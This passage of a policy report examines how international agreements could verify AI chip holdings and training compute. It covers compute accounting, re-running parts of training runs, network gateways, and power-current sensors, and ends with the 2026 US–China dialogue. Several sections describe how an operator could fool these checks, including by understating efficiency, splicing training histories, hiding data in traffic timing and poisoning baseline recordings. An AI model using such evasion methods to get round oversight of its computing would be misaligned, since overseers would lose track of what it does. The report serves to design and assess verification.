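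China has objected to the idea of tracking chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "back doors" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for location features. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors, and the regulator did not publish evidence of any. The regulator suspected, as missile owners did of foreign tags, that a device that reports a location might also report other things or accept commands.

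A reciprocal register would have to overcome that objection. Each side could examine the other's verification software and take apart randomly chosen chips, as Fetter and Garwin suggested for tags. Both would have to declare their own chips, including those made by Chinese companies, and let inspectors into some of their most valuable buildings. Baker thinks disclosing the locations of data centres would be manageable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were. Letting inspectors near the chips is harder, because the models and data on them are trade secrets and sometimes state secrets. He thinks it would be manageable only if engineers first develop ways to check a chip without revealing what is on it.

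Baker also found that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one, and he recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments can expand. An American record of exported chips could supply some of what such a system needs, including tested location checks, a habit of reporting sales and a partial list of who holds which chips. But the early nuclear systems were agreements between the states concerned, while the Commerce Department would keep its record to stop chips from reaching China. Chinese officials would therefore have good reason to treat it as an intelligence file on their suppliers.

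## Declaring the computing power used to train AI models

A chip register lists objects, whereas a compute declaration reports an activity. The declaring company or state gives the number of chips it used for a piece of work, where and for how long it used them, the total number of operations in FLOP, and the purpose. A developer might declare, for example, that it trained a language model on 8,000 chips at one site from 1 March to 29 May, using 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors can look for a listed chip at any time, but once a training run ends, only the finished model, some records and the staff's memories remain. To check the declaration, inspectors must either have measured the run while it was going on or rely on what the developer kept.

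The developer can calculate the total in two ways. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and achieves 40% of that, 8,000 chips deliver about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The other way starts from the model. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and each token (a word or part of a word in the training text). A model with 200 billion parameters and 21 trillion tokens therefore needs

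6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2.1 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the two results disagree, at least one of the declared figures is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the figures are right, because the developer supplied all of them.

### Who has to report, and to whom

So far, governments have asked companies for this information under domestic law. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarises the American, European and Californian rules. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies calculated the figure themselves, and the order did not provide for anyone else to measure it. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

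The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it, and must test the model for serious risks. The developer supplies the figure here too, but the Commission can follow up a figure it doubts. Since August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents, examine the model and fine the company.

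California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must publish safety information and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general can sue violators for penalties of up to $1 million. Developers do not have to report how many FLOP they used, so in practice each one decides whether it has crossed the threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold and gives oversight to an office within the state's financial regulator.

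None of these laws lets one government check another's training runs. Inspectors making such checks would need a way to test a declaration from a state that might be lying.

### A balance for computing power

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a counterpart of the nuclear material balance for data centres, which they call compute accounting. Inspectors estimate how much computing a site did and subtract everything the operator declared:

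unaccounted compute = measured use − declared use.

If the declared work explains nearly all the use, the site had no room for a large secret training run.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips of the kind described above, which deliver about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. The operator declares 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training, 0.8 × 10²⁵ for inference (running finished models for users) and 0.2 × 10²⁵ for experiments. That leaves 0.1 × 10²⁵, or 10²⁴ FLOP, unaccounted for. This would be enough for one training run at the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, which bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

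But a 5% error in measuring use would be about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is larger than the gap. If the 5% is a standard deviation, the factor of 3.3 from nuclear accounting means inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting secret use only if it reached about 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To catch a single run of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to measure the site's use to within about 1%.

| Chips at the site | Use in 90 days (FLOP) | 5% error (FLOP) | Secret use detectable with 95% probability (FLOP) |
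|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 5.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 5.1 × 10²⁶ |

As at a reprocessing plant, the error grows with the size of the site while the amount that matters stays the same. The balance would work at the two smaller sites but not the largest if the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP, and at none of the three if it were 10²⁴.

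Even 5% may be optimistic. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest converting a site's energy use into an approximate number of FLOP, but warn that this may reveal only large violations. The conversion is difficult because the share of a chip's capacity in use varies with the work it is doing, from below 1% to around 90% according to Baker and colleagues. They know of no simple way to work out a chip's rate of computation from outside.

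An operator could exploit this uncertainty by understating its own efficiency. Suppose it declares that one training run occupied all 10,000 chips for 90 days at 40% use. If the chips really achieved 44%, the run finished in about 82 days, leaving eight days for another 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared work, even though the declared total was true. To catch this, inspectors would have to know how fast the declared work should have run. Baker and colleagues list this kind of prediction among the problems researchers still have to solve.

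### Re-running pieces of a training run

Inspectors can also check the declared work directly. A training run is a long series of small changes to the model's parameters, so an inspector can repeat part of it. Shavit proposes that the developer save snapshots of the model during training, along with the code and data used between them. The inspector randomly picks two consecutive snapshots, runs the same code on the same data starting from the first, and compares the result with the second.

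If a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer invented 100 of them, re-running 50 at random would expose at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. This would take 5% of the original run's computing. For the run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than MIRI's treaty would allow for any training run. Dividing the run into 10,000 intervals would cut the computing needed for 50 checks to a tenth, but the developer would have to store ten times as many snapshots.

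Random checks are poor at finding a forgery confined to one place. A developer might join parts of two unrelated runs and present them as one. Only the interval containing the join would then fail, and a sample of 50 out of 1,000 intervals has a 5% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest also running tests that need little computation on every interval, such as looking for sudden jumps in the parameters. Inspectors could also require the developer to use random starting values and a random data order, which would make it much harder to prepare a false history in advance.

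Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. A random data order is also impossible when the model generates some of its own training data during training. Even a faithful re-run may not match the original exactly, because some results depend on the type of hardware and on small random variations in how it works. Inspectors would have to decide how much difference to tolerate.

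A re-run requires the model, its data and its code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose doing the re-run in a small "trusted cluster". The inspectors would supply and guard the chips, while the developer would control the surrounding building and limit what information could leave. Fetter proposed a warhead detector with a similar aim, which showed only a yes or no.

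Successful re-runs are good evidence that the declared training took place. They do not show that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors would still need to monitor the site.

### Monitoring the network

A secret training run is of limited use to a developer that cannot get the results out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway device that would record everything passing between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash the traffic and send the inspectors only the hashes. The operator could monitor the link to the inspectors through a splitter in the optical fibre, to confirm that nothing else was being sent.

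Inspectors could later ask for the data behind any hash. The operator would send it to a secure facility, which would check that it matched the hash and that the declared work had produced it. As in the escrow scheme for North Korea, the operator could not rewrite its records after learning what the inspectors wanted to see. If 0.1% of the records were false, inspectors making 3,200 random requests would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the site had.

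An operator might try to hide results in unused parts of ordinary messages or in their timing. The device would therefore overwrite the unused parts and forward the messages at new times. It would not have to block every leak, because leaking a hidden 100-gigabyte model at one kilobyte a second would take more than three years.

The device is only a design so far. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would not stop a secret run inside the building, and someone could carry the results out on a disk unless guards or cameras monitored the doors.

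### Reading a chip's electric current

Monitoring power use could reveal secret work as it happens. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) notes that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. It also notes that nobody had systematically tested whether programs that classify workloads still work when the operator tries to fool them. Researchers have since begun such tests, using much more detailed measurements.

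For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current in five-second samples while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Training was recognisable mainly because the chip regularly stops to update the model's parameters, which makes its power dip briefly. Their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before.

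They then disguised the training in four ways. The program detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, without having been given examples of the disguise being tested. The fourth mixed small updates with a lot of inference, and the detection rate fell to between 48% and 88%. An extra rule that checked for the dip raised the rate to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so even an operator that escaped detection would have got less training out of its chips.

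Two months later, Kimpson (2026) took the opposite approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He recorded the chip's supply current during declared work and had the program flag anything different, so it needed no examples of forbidden training. Over a day of recordings, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes he scored, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours when only declared work was running. That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate, a site with 10,000 chips would have about 27,000 false alarms a day.

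The approach also depends on the initial recordings being honest. Kimpson showed that an operator could hide one kind of training from the program by secretly training a model while inspectors were recording normal work. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level made the program miss that kind completely. The program also raised no alarms on honest work, so the inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Operators of a reprocessing plant could spoil near-real-time accountancy in much the same way.

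Each experiment used a single chip, the same type in both, and Kimpson's model was tiny by current standards. Nobody has shown that the methods work across thousands of chips, or against an operator that keeps changing its disguise to evade the detector. The sensors could also be used for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier studies that recovered a model's structure and parameters from similar signals.

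Chips could in principle report their own work by signing a record of every program they run. This would give inspectors the most precise evidence, but they would have to trust the chip's security. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough, since researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' products. If the flaws were in the hardware, replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

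| Check | What it can show | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running parts of a run | That declared training took place | Limited experiments | Model, data and code |
| Network monitoring | That traffic matches declared work | Design only | Users' messages and results |
| Current sensors | That a chip is training, or doing undeclared work | Tests on one chip | Model structure and parameters |
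| Records signed by the chip | Which programs a chip ran | Some features on sale, with doubtful security | Code and data, if the security fails |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Work missing from the records | Could start soon | Whatever the staff know |

### How computing power differs from plutonium

The computing balance for a data centre resembles the material balance for a reprocessing plant, except that it has no closing stock. At Tokai, workers eventually opened the gloveboxes and found most of the missing plutonium, but past computing leaves no material to measure. If the sensors at the 10,000-chip site fail for a week, up to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP could go unrecorded, and no later measurement could recover the missing figure. The finished model is little help, because its size does not show how long the developer trained it.

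Lawful and forbidden work also use the same chips. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium by measuring its enrichment, but a chip that trained a banned model looks the same as one that answered customers' questions. Sites that mainly do inference therefore need to be accounted for as carefully as those that mainly do training. When a model learns from text it generates itself, part of the training run is inference, so the two categories overlap.

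The balance covers one site at a time. Rahman's modelling suggests that a determined developer could split a training run that exceeds any existing or proposed threshold across many unregistered sites, though the cost would rise steeply with the size of the run.

Another difference is that the amount of computing that matters keeps falling. The IAEA has used 8 kg as its significant quantity of plutonium for decades. Rahman uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched with 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four years, and a balance that could detect the larger training run would not detect the smaller one.

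Copying a model takes almost no computing. If a state stole or downloaded a model that someone else had trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, its own account of computing use would still balance. Any further training would appear in the account, but it might need only a small fraction of the original amount. Stealing plutonium, by contrast, leaves the owner with less of it, and the loss may appear in the owner's records.

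### Lower limits and larger sites

Governments could lower the limit on training compute as algorithms improve. MIRI's draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets a low initial limit that the parties could change. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Many leading models of 2025 were only slightly above the ban's threshold, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. Inspectors would have to check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, since such research may need very few chips.

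A lower limit on training compute might keep dangerous models under control for longer, but it would make violations harder to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine which parts of verification would stop working as the limit fell. They think inspectors could keep monitoring declared chips and following new ones from the factory. If inspectors could not tell what a declared site was doing, its power could be cut off, and checking that chips are switched off is much easier than checking what they are computing. They expect verification to fail first at finding hidden sites.

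Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s. At the speed assumed above, a site just below that size could do 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days but would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶. To exceed a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a cheater would therefore have to build a site that satellites can find, wait most of a year, or divide the work. Satellites would do little to help enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the same site could reach in three days.

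According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings for only 15% of the total, partly because it looked only for large sites. Intelligence agencies could presumably find more, but knowing who owns a chip is not enough to determine what it computed.

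Governments could also combine several kinds of evidence, as Wasil and colleagues recommend, so that one method might catch what another missed. If three independent methods each had a 60% chance of exposing a secret run, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The chance would be lower if the same action could defeat several methods, and an operator that controls a building might defeat the current sensors, the network device and the cameras together. A whistleblower or a foreign intelligence agency would be a more independent source, which is one reason Baker and colleagues give people as large a part in verification as devices.

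These replies are fairly convincing for a limit of around 10²⁶ FLOP and known sites of up to perhaps 100,000 chips, if the sensors work as well in a data centre as they have on one chip. They are much weaker for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because the error in accounting for compute at a single large site could hide several forbidden runs.

### The US–China dialogue of 2026

The United States and China began talks on AI in 2026, but so far these have concerned risks and accidents. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue, which the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Both governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's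 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), say the two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next round due by November, and have a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The quoted passages do not mention declarations of computing power or verification.

The governments also left open which incidents they would report and what information they would share, as the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) noted. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the September agreement might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries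 would allow.

In November, Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such an exchange could improve both countries' tests, but it would not tell either government how many large training runs the other had carried out, or where.
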